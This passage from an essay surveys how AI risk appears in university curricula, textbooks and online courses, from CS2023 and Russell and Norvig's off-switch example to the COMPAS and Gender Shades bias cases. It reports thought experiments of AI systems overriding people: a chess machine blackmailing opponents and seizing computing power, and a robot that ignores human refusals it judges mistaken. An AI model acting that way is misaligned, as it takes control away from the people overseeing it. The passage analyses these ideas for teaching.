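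The committee probably knew about loss of control as a risk. It included Peter Norvig of Google, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, and its members had considered that book's treatment of ethics. In a note in the July 2022 draft, they wrote that the ethics of machine learning "differs substantially from general AI ethics discussions", and gave the textbook as an example of the latter. In the next draft, the ethics of machine learning became core, with an emphasis on real data and case studies. This suggests that the committee preferred harms that students can find in a data set and measure, such as bias. In 2022, loss of control had fewer cases that students could download and analyze. The committee may have judged it too speculative for curriculum guidelines, or expected teachers to raise it under the topic of human oversight.

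The committee left teachers some freedom. According to the AI section, it is "imperative" that they keep up with current advances and consider whether to teach them. In that passage, the August 2023 draft gave the document's life as ten years, while the final report refers only to its "expected life". A lecturer who considers adding a class on alignment is following this advice, whether or not they decide to add it.

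### Updates and guidelines for AI degrees

CS2023 may be updated before ten years have passed. ACM announced the guidelines as primarily an online resource, partly so that they could be updated more often. In February 2026, four members of the original steering committee revisited them at the main American conference on computer science education in a two-page item, *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI* (Kumar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026). The item is a discussion among its authors, and a new set of core topics would have to go through a much longer process.

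Much of the new work on curricula concerns degrees in AI itself. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports that experts wanted the computing core to include a required foundational AI course, which many departments offer only as an advanced elective. They also wanted basic AI literacy to include ethics and societal impact. A required AI course would leave more time for teaching risk than a few hours spread over other subjects.

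The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments, then brought together 29 people from 29 institutions at workshops in Atlanta and Phoenix. CRA's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026) presents their recommendations for undergraduate AI programs. Participants started from what graduates should know and be able to do, and worked backwards to the courses. Such recommendations can appear within months of a meeting, whereas CS2023 took three years, but they lack the joint endorsement of ACM, IEEE and AAAI.

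The accreditors' draft criteria for AI degrees would have more force. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2025) released a first version for a year of comment. The version that went forward to the November 2026 vote, in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), would require at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing. It lists seven fundamental topics, including "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". The other six are technical, from heuristic search to the infrastructure for running AI systems.

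That wording is broader and much less specific than CS2023's. It lists security alongside ethics, which the common AI core of CS2023 does not, but it mentions no particular harm. A department could satisfy it with a full course on alignment or with a few lessons on data protection and fairness. Students who choose a degree in AI would therefore have some guarantee of hearing about its risks, but not about the largest ones.

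All of these documents depend on departments to carry them out. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) found no documented case of a university that had applied the ACM guidelines to its whole curriculum.

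## What have AI textbooks and large online courses said about risk?

CS2023 leaves alignment out of its AI topics, but the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has explained the problem in its first chapter since 2020. Stuart Russell of Berkeley wrote it with Peter Norvig, who sat on the CS2023 committee. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the textbook, according to the author's note in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on controlling AI.

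Some of the best-known machine learning textbooks contain almost nothing about harm, while a recent one is almost entirely about it. The online courses that introduced the most beginners to AI discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but mostly to explain why learners needn't worry about it.

### The first three editions of Russell and Norvig

The first edition came out in 1995 and ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell took the idea from a David Lodge novel, in which an aspiring literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The critics are dismayed because they had thought only about winning the argument. Russell suspected that AI researchers, who wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people, had likewise hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. As Russell recalls,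 the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

The second edition (2003) added a section called "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence" to a philosophy chapter near the end of the book. The section listed six risks, including the loss of jobs, the loss of privacy and the end of the human race.

The third edition (2010) kept most of the list but replaced privacy with the use of AI for "undesirable ends". *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the other headings: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, people losing their sense of being unique, and a loss of accountability. The textbook has a paragraph or two on each of these five risks and three and a half pages on the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. MIRI, a nonprofit that had worried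 about loss of control for years, was delighted to see its work in a mainstream textbook.

More than half of the section on risk in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) is about extinction, and none of its six headings is about bias. CS2023, by contrast, covers bias in detail and omits extinction. The textbook's section takes up only about half of one percent of the book, starting on page 1034 and ending before the chapter summary on page 1040.

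Students who read only the opening chapter learned even less about risk. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011) found a mention of the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours, on page 12. On page 27, Russell and Norvig called it "a concern" to guarantee that what researchers create is "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for AI that reliably wishes people no harm. They promised to return to the subject in Chapter 26, about a thousand pages later.

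### Wrong beliefs, wrong goals and learning that drifts

In those three and a half pages, Russell and Norvig asked whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software and looked at three possible sources of danger.

One risk is that the system's model of the world is wrong. A missile defense system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions of people. Older software can fail in much the same way, as the Therac-25 did when its program skipped the turntable check.

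Another risk is that the system has the wrong objective. Russell and Norvig imagine designers who want to reduce human suffering and express this as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. The system tries to minimize total human suffering over time. But people will always find some way to suffer, even in paradise, so the best plan under this rule is to kill everyone as soon as possible. The fault is in the utility function the designers wrote, since the system makes no error of fact or logic in following it.

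The third source of risk is learning that changes the system into something its designers didn't intend. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious of the three and unique to AI. They quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave humans far behind.

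They discussed a remedy proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Designers should build in a wish not to harm people from the start, while recognizing that their design may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. Fixing the machine's values and letting them develop both have drawbacks. If engineers in 1800 had built a very powerful AI with the morals of their day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that revises its own values might notice that people think it fine to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and apply the same reasoning to people.

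The section also included a thought experiment from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. A program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. Russell and Norvig concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

This is a good short introduction to catastrophic risk, and most of its ideas still appear in courses on alignment. But much of it surveys other people's suggestions, and it had no effect on the technical chapters. Students spent more than a thousand pages learning to build machines that pursue whatever objective the designer writes down before reading, in a chapter on philosophy, that doing so might kill everyone.

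### The fourth edition rejects the fixed objective

Russell changed his mind after the third edition. He writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he was convinced that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity and belonged in mainstream research. While he was working on the next edition, NZ Herald reported his admission that the authors "got it all wrong".

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In a section of the first chapter called "Beneficial machines", they describe what they call the standard model of AI, in which a designer gives the machine a complete objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. They call this a useful guide for research so far but "probably not the right model in the long run".

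The standard model suits chess, because the rules define winning, but it doesn't suit a self-driving car. If the objective is to reach the destination safely, the safest choice is to stay in the garage, since any trip carries some risk from other drivers. The designer has to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake. It's hard to make all of these decisions in advance.

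In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig suggest that even a chess-playing machine could be dangerous if it can reason about the world outside the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make rustling noises during the opponent's thinking time, or seize extra computing power. They say this behavior would not be insane, because it would follow logically from making victory the machine's only goal.

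They define the value alignment problem as achieving agreement between "our true preferences" and the objective people put into the machine. Researchers who get the objective wrong in a laboratory can reset the system and try again. They may not be able to do so once a capable system is deployed, and the more intelligent the system, the worse the consequences of a mistake.

Two comparisons later in the chapter illustrate the point. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and regretted it when he touched his food and his family. The second comparison, the gorilla problem, is about power. Gorillas and humans descend from a common ancestor, but gorillas now have essentially no control over their own future because the human branch became more intelligent. Russell and Norvig consider whether people should therefore stop work on AI. They answer that people design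 AI, which isn't a black box from outer space, so a loss of control would result from a design failure.

That answer makes the risk look like something an engineer can work on, which is probably good for students, but it may also be too comforting. Engineers train a neural network rather than writing its behavior line by line, so it may learn something other than what they intended, like the agent in the first section that kept going to where its coin used to be.

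Russell and Norvig's alternative is a machine that tries to achieve human objectives but is uncertain what they are. Such a machine has a reason to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from people's choices and accept correction. Russell later continued this argument in *If We Succeed* (2022). He granted that the standard model had been increasingly successful, but expected it to become untenable as AI moved into real-world uses where nobody can specify the objective completely.

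The rest of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* only partly follows its first chapter. They admit that almost all the technical material still reflects the standard model, because almost all AI research does. The new approach appears in scattered places: a proof about off-switches, a discussion of "assistance games" between a person and a machine that has to work out what the person wants, and a section on inferring people's preferences from their choices. The section on unknown preferences is about four pages long in the international version of the fourth edition, according to its table of contents.

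The ethics section near the end grew much more, from six pages to nineteen. It covers autonomous weapons, surveillance and privacy, fairness and bias, transparency, the future of work, robot rights, and AI safety. Bias therefore appeared in the book in 2020, along with most of the other harms that ethics courses were discussing by then, but in the second-to-last chapter.

The Global Edition that Pearson issued in July 2024, Russell and Norvig (2024), is still the fourth edition, and there is no sign of a fifth. The standard textbook's largest change in its coverage of risk therefore predates the release of ChatGPT, and the book has not had a full revision since.

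### Why an uncertain machine would let people switch it off

The textbook's main example of the new approach is a robot called Robbie that has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet but doesn't know how much she would like it. *Human Compatible* gives the same example with numbers, which Russell and Song used in *Decision Networks and VPI*, a 2021 lecture for Berkeley's general AI course.

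Suppose the room's value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. If Robbie books it at once, the result is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range. Doing nothing is worth 0, so a robot with only these two options would book the room.

Robbie's third option is to propose the booking and let Harriet stop it. There is a 60% chance that the room is worth more than 0 to her, in which case she agrees and the average value is 30, halfway between 0 and 60. There is a 40% chance that it's worth less than 0, in which case she refuses and gets 0. The value of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than the value of booking at once. The gain comes entirely from the 40% of cases in which Harriet prevents a bad booking and avoids an average loss of 20.

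The proof works the same way for any range of beliefs. *G* is the total gain from outcomes Harriet would like, and *L* is the total loss from those she wouldn't, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*. Letting her veto the action, or in the extreme case switch Robbie off, removes the losses, so it is worth *G*. Asking is therefore better whenever *L* is more than zero, which means Robbie sees some chance that she would dislike the result. If Robbie is certain she'd like it, the two options are worth the same, and Robbie has no incentive to ask.

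The result is elegant and fits into a lecture on decision theory that students would attend anyway. But it assumes that Harriet will approve the booking when it's good for her and refuse it when it's bad, and that Robbie knows this. It also assumes that asking doesn't inconvenience her. If Harriet is busy and the interruption lowers her utility by more than 8, Robbie should book without asking.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works out what happens when Harriet's answer may be wrong. If the chance of a wrong answer is *e*, whichever option she would prefer, Robbie gets a share 1 − *e* of the possible gains *G* and suffers a share *e* of the possible losses *L*, so asking is worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*. Asking is worth less than acting at once when *e* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). In the original example, *G* is 18 and *L* is 8, so Robbie stops asking if Harriet is wrong more than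 about 31% of the time.

The robot, Robbie, waits far less readily when it's confident. Neth considers a range from −10 to +90, where Robbie is 90% sure that Harriet wants the room.

| | Value from −40 to +60 | Value from −10 to +90 |
|---|---|---|
| Booking at once | 10 | 40 |
| Asking, if Harriet is always right | 18 | 40.5 |
| Error rate above which Robbie stops asking | About 31% | About 1.2% |

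An error rate of 5% in the second case shows why. Of 1,000 such bookings, Harriet wants 900 and doesn't want 100. Robbie hears "no" 95 times when she means it, and obeying saves her an average of 5 each time, or 475 in total. But Robbie also hears "no" 45 times when she wants the room, and obeying then loses her an average of 45 each time, or 2,025 in total. A robot that aims to do what is best for Harriet would therefore ignore her refusals.

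People give wrong answers about what they want when they mishear the question, lie, deceive themselves, or hide their preferences for tactical reasons. Neth points out that a machine designed to assume people never do this would understand them badly and do poorly at many useful tasks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) had already extended the model to calculate the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any degree of human irrationality, so researchers knew about this limit three years before the fourth edition. Russell and Norvig's chapter on ethics also discusses how hard it is to infer preferences from behavior, and the possibility that people don't have consistent preferences.

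Neth also objects that the machine may have reason not to learn. The proof resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, but that theorem assumes a machine that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case might avoid information because it could be misleading. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should allow for its own mistakes. Refusing free information can then sometimes be rational.

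The example has an even larger gap for students who mostly know AI through ChatGPT. Robbie explicitly calculates the value of each option and picks the best, but as Neth notes, nothing in the design of a large language model obviously corresponds to such a rule. The proof also assumes that the machine has Harriet's welfare as its goal. Ensuring this when the goal results from training is a large part of the alignment problem, and the proof doesn't address it.

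Russell and Norvig's summary in their first chapter overstates what the Robbie example shows. They write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. This holds for Robbie, but not for machines in general, because a designer could reward a machine for accepting shutdown. An instructor who presented Robbie as a solution to loss of control would be overselling it. The example is still an excellent exercise in finding the assumption that a safety argument depends on.

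### Machine learning textbooks before and after ChatGPT

The textbooks that the deep learning generation studied contained much less about risk. *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, for years the standard graduate text on neural networks, has no chapter on ethics or safety. It explains adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail, but presents them as a way to train better models and treats their importance for security as beyond its scope. Bengio later led the *International AI Safety Report*.

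Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018) covers the kind of AI in which goals matter most, since a reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a section of the final chapter on designing rewards, they warn that a system may find unexpected ways to earn them, some of them dangerous. They mention Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Sutton and Barto say that safety needs careful attention, but see the hazards as related to ones that engineers have long managed in control systems. That view is reasonable for a robot arm, but less obviously right for a system that can anticipate what the engineers will do.

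*Retrospect and Prospect*, the closing chapter of Poole and Mackworth's general AI textbook (second edition, 2017), raises ethics largely as a list of questions, such as whether there should be ethical codes for robots as well as for people, and whether robots should have rights. Poole and Mackworth are sure that codes are necessary and expect new laws on liability, but they leave most of the questions for the reader to answer. The third edition (2023) has a whole chapter on the social impact of AI.

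Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) shows how far expectations had shifted since Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook. The first chapter briefly discusses ethics, covering bias, weapons, the concentration of power and existential risk. The last chapter, written with the philosopher Travis LaCroix, is entirely about ethics. It uses "value alignment" as a broad heading for bias, fairness and the difficulty of explaining what a model does, then covers deliberate misuse and the effects on jobs and the environment. A course that assigned this chapter under the title "alignment" might spend most of its time on fairness.

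*Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook on language technology, uses "alignment" much more narrowly. In the 2025 drafts of the third edition, available online, the word mostly names a stage in training. A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Then they adjust it using people's judgments of its answers, much as in the Stanford slides on the alignment problem.

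These methods serve alignment in the wider sense, since they make a model do more of what its users want. But a student can learn them thoroughly without asking whether they would work on a system that has learned what pleases the people judging it. Jurafsky and Martin discuss other harms, including false answers, abusive language and leaks of private data.

A search for "alignment" in textbooks or syllabi will find at least three subjects: the gap between what people want and what a machine pursues, AI ethics in general, and a procedure for making chatbots more helpful. ChatGPT made the procedure famous, so part of any increase in the word's use after 2022 reflects a new engineering topic rather than new interest in risk.

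### A whole textbook on safety

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks, is a textbook devoted to the risks of AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The book came out at the end of 2024 with a 2025 imprint and is free online. It is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, who don't need to have studied AI or philosophy.

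Hendrycks's textbook starts with catastrophic risk and sorts it into four kinds. Malicious use includes bioterrorism and the use of AI to concentrate power. An AI race could push armies or companies to cut corners on safety. Organizational risks are accidents caused by how a laboratory is run, and "rogue AIs" are systems that people can no longer control. The section on rogue AIs covers machines that exploit a flawed measure of success, goals that drift, the pursuit of power, and deception. It includes two of Russell and Norvig's three sources of danger, a wrong objective and learning that drifts, but none of the three corresponds to an AI race or a careless laboratory. Hendrycks treats competition and bad management as causes of catastrophe in their own right, and about half the book covers problems other than the technical one.

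The chapter on safety engineering may be the most useful for ordinary computer science students. It teaches backup systems, fail-safes, giving each component only the access it needs, and using several layers of defense against accidents. It then covers the limits of looking for a single broken part, and accidents that arise from a whole organization. Little of it concerns superintelligence. Leveson and Turner drew much the same lessons from the Therac-25 in 1993, so a department that already teaches that case could add this chapter without changing its approach.

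Hendrycks leaves out many of the harms that fill ethics courses. He writes that others have already dealt well with misinformation, privacy breaches, environmental damage and several other present problems, and that he prefers to concentrate on large and sometimes irreversible threats for which societies are unprepared. He still gives fairness about eleven pages and includes material on inequality, but the balance between present harms and large-scale threats is roughly the reverse of that in CS2023.

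The selection makes the book a better source on catastrophic risk than any general AI textbook, but a poor choice as the only reading for a course on AI and society. The book also argues for a position. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, recommends it on the opening page as the most comprehensive "case that AI raises catastrophic risks" and says it's worth reading even for people who disagree with some of the arguments. An instructor who wanted students to weigh that case would also need to assign some of its critics.

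### What beginners heard about superintelligence

Far more people have taken a free online course on AI than have read any of these books. Two courses released before ChatGPT each enrolled more than a million people, and both told beginners that superintelligence was not a serious worry.

In 2019 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, launched "AI For Everyone" on Coursera, the online course company he co-founded. The four-week course requires no programming. Its last week covers AI and society, including bias, attacks on AI systems, harmful uses such as deepfakes, and jobs. That week opens with a lecture on having a realistic view of AI, in which Ng uses the story of Goldilocks to argue for a view between two extremes. He says that people who expect superintelligent machines or killer robots soon are too optimistic about the technology, and that people who expect AI research to collapse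 are too pessimistic. Elsewhere in the course he says that AI able to do everything a person can may be decades or even centuries away.

The lecture treats fear of superintelligence as premature. Beginners heard little about the separate question of whether people could control such a system if someone built it. In 2019 this view was common among AI researchers, and it was a sensible way to calm an audience that knew AI from films. But it depends on the forecast that superintelligence is far off, and researchers now expect it much sooner than they did then.

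The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched "Elements of AI" in 2018, initially to teach the basics to one percent of Finland's population. Its sixth and last part covers the implications of AI and argues at some length that the Terminator films mislead people about the technology. The course describes the theory that an AI system could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, and calls it unrealistic. It argues that each improvement would leave harder problems to solve, so progress would slow down, much as human science needs ever more people and money. It adds that a machine on its own would lack the resources of a whole society, and that people would still decide how to use the technology. The course then covers bias, privacy and changes in work.

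This argument is better than Ng's because it doesn't depend on a date. It directly counters Good's intelligence explosion, and its point about harder problems is strong. Its weakness is that it assumes the machine works alone. If many copies of a system help a company with its research, they have access to money, computers and staff. The argument also doesn't address Russell and Norvig's concern about wrong objectives, which applies to any capable system in a position to do damage, even without an intelligence explosion.

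After ChatGPT, Ng returned to the subject in his late-2023 course "Generative AI for Everyone", which explicitly discusses human extinction along with bias and job losses. He remains unconvinced of the extinction risk. He argues that people already steer things more powerful than any individual, such as companies and governments, and that airplanes are safe and useful although pilots can't control them perfectly. He also expects AI to help with other threats to humanity, such as pandemics. His conclusion has hardly changed, but he now treats extinction as a concern he has to address with reasons, even in a beginner's course.

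Fewer people heard the material on risk than enrolment figures suggest. Free courses are quick to join, and most people who join one never finish. Ng's 2019 course and Helsinki's both cover superintelligence in the final part, which the fewest students reach.

### Was any of it taught?

University textbooks have the same problem. In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig estimate that each of the 27 chapters takes about a week of lectures, so the whole book takes two semesters. They advise instructors who have only one semester to select chapters. An instructor who has to drop about half the book can easily drop a chapter on philosophy that no later chapter depends on. The book's use at over a thousand universities in 2010 is therefore very weak evidence that students there learned about the risk of a wrong objective.

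Moving the problem to the first chapter in 2020 made students more likely to encounter it, since nearly every course that uses the book starts there. But instructors often treat an introduction as background reading and examine students on search and probability. Placing the Robbie and Harriet example in the chapter on decisions may matter more. It is next to a standard topic that many courses cover, so an instructor can teach it without setting aside time for ethics.

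Russell and Song's lecture at Berkeley first works through whether to take an umbrella and how much a weather forecast is worth, then applies the same method to a machine that doesn't know what people want. The machine example takes up the last slides, so the class could have run out of time before reaching it. Russell was also teaching his own material, so he wasn't a typical instructor.

The off-switch problem also appears in the University of Lübeck's *Intelligent Agents Summary*, from a German course in the winter of 2023–24, along with the claim that a robot with suitable uncertainty would allow people to turn it off. The slides credit Russell's public talks, not the textbook. A count of universities that had adopted the fourth edition could have missed this lesson, and it would have included many courses that never got past the first chapter.

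## How did bias become the main AI risk taught in class?

Bias was not among the six risks that Russell and Norvig listed in 2010, and the AI section of CS2013 didn't mention it. By the end of the decade it was the standard lesson in AI ethics. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) found that bias was the most common topic in the standalone AI ethics courses it examined, covered in 87% of them.

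The idea that computer systems can be biased was already old. Moor had written about SABRE's slanted flight suggestions in 1985, and Friedman and Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996. After 2016, teachers also had two studies of AI systems then in use, which found error rates that differed sharply by race or skin color.

### The COMPAS dispute

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the COMPAS algorithm turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending,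 and any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False alarm rate: share of non-reoffenders with a score above 4 | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of reoffenders with a score of 4 or less | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of those scoring above 4 who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

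The resulting article, "Machine Bias", concluded from COMPAS's false alarms and misses that it was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that precision was the right test, and that a high score meant nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data. A defendant who would never reoffend has reason to care most about false alarms, while a judge who reads the score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone.

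### Why the score could not pass both tests

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that no such score could meet both sides' demands at once. The argument needs only arithmetic and is now a common classroom exercise.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B will reoffend. A score has a precision of 0.7 for both groups, so 70% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. Its miss rate is 0.3 for both, so it fails to flag 30% of the people who reoffend.

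| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone the score flags | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Someone in Group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in Group B. Chouldechova's formula gives the same result for any numbers, where *p* is the share of a group who reoffend:

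false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the odds of reoffending, *p* / (1 − *p*), which are 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score produces no false alarms.

A designer therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. The designer could leave the score alone, so that innocent members of Group A are wrongly flagged more often. Another option is to lower Group A's false alarm rate to 7.5% while keeping the precision at 0.7, but by the formula, the score would then miss 82.5% of Group A's reoffenders. The designer could instead keep the miss rates equal and let Group B's false alarm rate rise to 30%. Group B would then have 240 false alarms and 140 correct flags, so a high-risk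 label would be right only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for Group A. A more accurate score would shrink these gaps but not remove them.

The best choice depends on what happens to the people the score flags. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a long sentence to everyone with a high score and a short one to everyone else. If the sentences are twelve months and two months, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 5 months in Group A and 2.75 in Group B. But she notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false alarm then does the person much less harm, and failing to flag someone who needs help may be the worse mistake.

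The formula also explains much of the racial gap in false alarm rates in Broward County. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a miss rate of 37%. If it had achieved those figures for both races, the different reoffending rates would still have produced false alarm rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones, a gap about three quarters as large as the one ProPublica reported.

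### Gender Shades

The second case involved no such dilemma. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They suspected that existing test sets hid failures, because about 80% of people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. So they built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels.

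| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that published only overall accuracy could have called any of these products ready for sale. Even separate figures for men and women, or for darker and lighter skin, would have hidden how badly they did on women with darker skin.

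The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the parliament included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

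*Gender Shades* is the easier case to teach because almost nobody defends the result. More varied training photographs would probably help, and improving accuracy for one group doesn't require reducing it for another. Students who know only this case may conclude that bias is a shortage of data, and they may not ask what the product is for. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that American police face recognition networks already included at least 117 million people. Software that works equally well on all groups is also more effective for mass surveillance.

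### Why bias suited computer science classes

By 2017 universities were under pressure to teach the ethics of technology. *Get out of the BAG!* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022) recounts how a New York Times opinion piece late that year accused academics of being "asleep at the wheel" on the subject. In the argument that followed, researchers started a public list of technology ethics courses, which had 259 entries by January 2021. That count includes courses that existed before they were listed, so it doesn't measure growth.

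Pressure was only part of why so many instructors chose bias over, say, jobs or loss of control. The more practical reason is that the lesson fits what a computer science class already does. Students in an introductory machine learning course learn to count a classifier's false alarms and misses. An instructor can turn this into a lesson on bias just by asking for the same counts separately for each race.

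The COMPAS data was also free to download. Julia Stoyanovich's 2019 course at New York University assigned "Machine Bias" for the first lecture and held a lab on the case three days later, using a notebook that combines text with runnable code. *Predicting Crime*, a lesson by Allen Downey, has students load the data, which covers 7,214 defendants in 53 columns, and calculate error rates. An instructor can grade this as a programming exercise rather than as an essay, since a correct program will report a false alarm rate of 45% for black defendants.

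Researchers also used the file heavily, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) calls it perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. A young lecturer who had written a thesis in the field would have known the data well and already had code for analyzing it.

Loss of control still had few cases that students could download. So bias probably became the main AI risk taught in class partly because it was the easiest to set as homework, which is little evidence of how serious it is compared with the others.

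### Does the exercise shrink injustice to a number?

Critics dislike the exercise for its convenience. *You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) surveyed 254 AI ethics courses and examined the full syllabi of 84. Several courses in computer science departments treated ethical problems as almost purely computational, and a few consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets. None of the courses listed a discussion of what its own discipline's methods might miss. Raji and her co-authors argue that this trains engineers to see themselves as lone rescuers. In practice, executives or salespeople often make the harmful decision, sometimes without telling the engineers how the company will use their work.

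Others object to the politics of the teaching. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a study of syllabi concluded that most undergraduate computing ethics teaching supports the status quo and seldom deals with race. In *Beyond case studies*, Rabb and Ozkan (2023) call removing bias from algorithms the dominant trend in data science ethics and propose teaching students about surveillance and power as well.

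The COMPAS file illustrates these critics' point because it records arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Suppose that Group B in the example reoffends as often as Group A, but the police catch only 200 of its 500 reoffenders. Then 300 of the 800 people listed as law-abiding did reoffend, and every rate calculated for Group B is wrong. A student could equalize the false alarm rates in such a file without changing who is jailed unfairly, and without considering whether a county should detain people based on a prediction at all.

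The file also has a simpler defect. Barenstein found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in it, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false alarm and miss rates, so the main finding of "Machine Bias" still holds. The precision figures do change, and the reoffending rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high. A student who calculates precision from the original file can therefore get a wrong answer that is marked correct. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, credits COMPAS with drawing attention to the subject. But it also repeats advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods, because results without context can mislead the debate on criminal justice.

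In *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stanford lecturer Ruth Starkman recalls teaching the ethics of technology for 30 years by having students apply broad ethical frameworks to computing problems. She says the conversations were very good but rarely led anyone to build a better system. She now has students devise their own metrics, rethink their code and document their data.

Another defense of the calculation is that it makes a hidden choice visible. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's count of at least 21 definitions of fairness, and argues that engineers need to state the conflicting assumptions behind whichever one they adopt. A student who has worked through the calculation for Groups A and B knows that no definition is neutral, and can ask a vendor who promises a "fair" score which definition the vendor is using. Chouldechova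 herself didn't think the formula settled the matter, and calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one."

This reply defends the calculation but not every assignment built on it. If students only have to write a program that equalizes two rates, the homework leaves out the choice that made the exercise worth setting. Having them also defend their choice and say where the reoffending figures came from addresses most of the criticism and adds little work. Harvard's 2017 session on hiring already required students to defend their choice.

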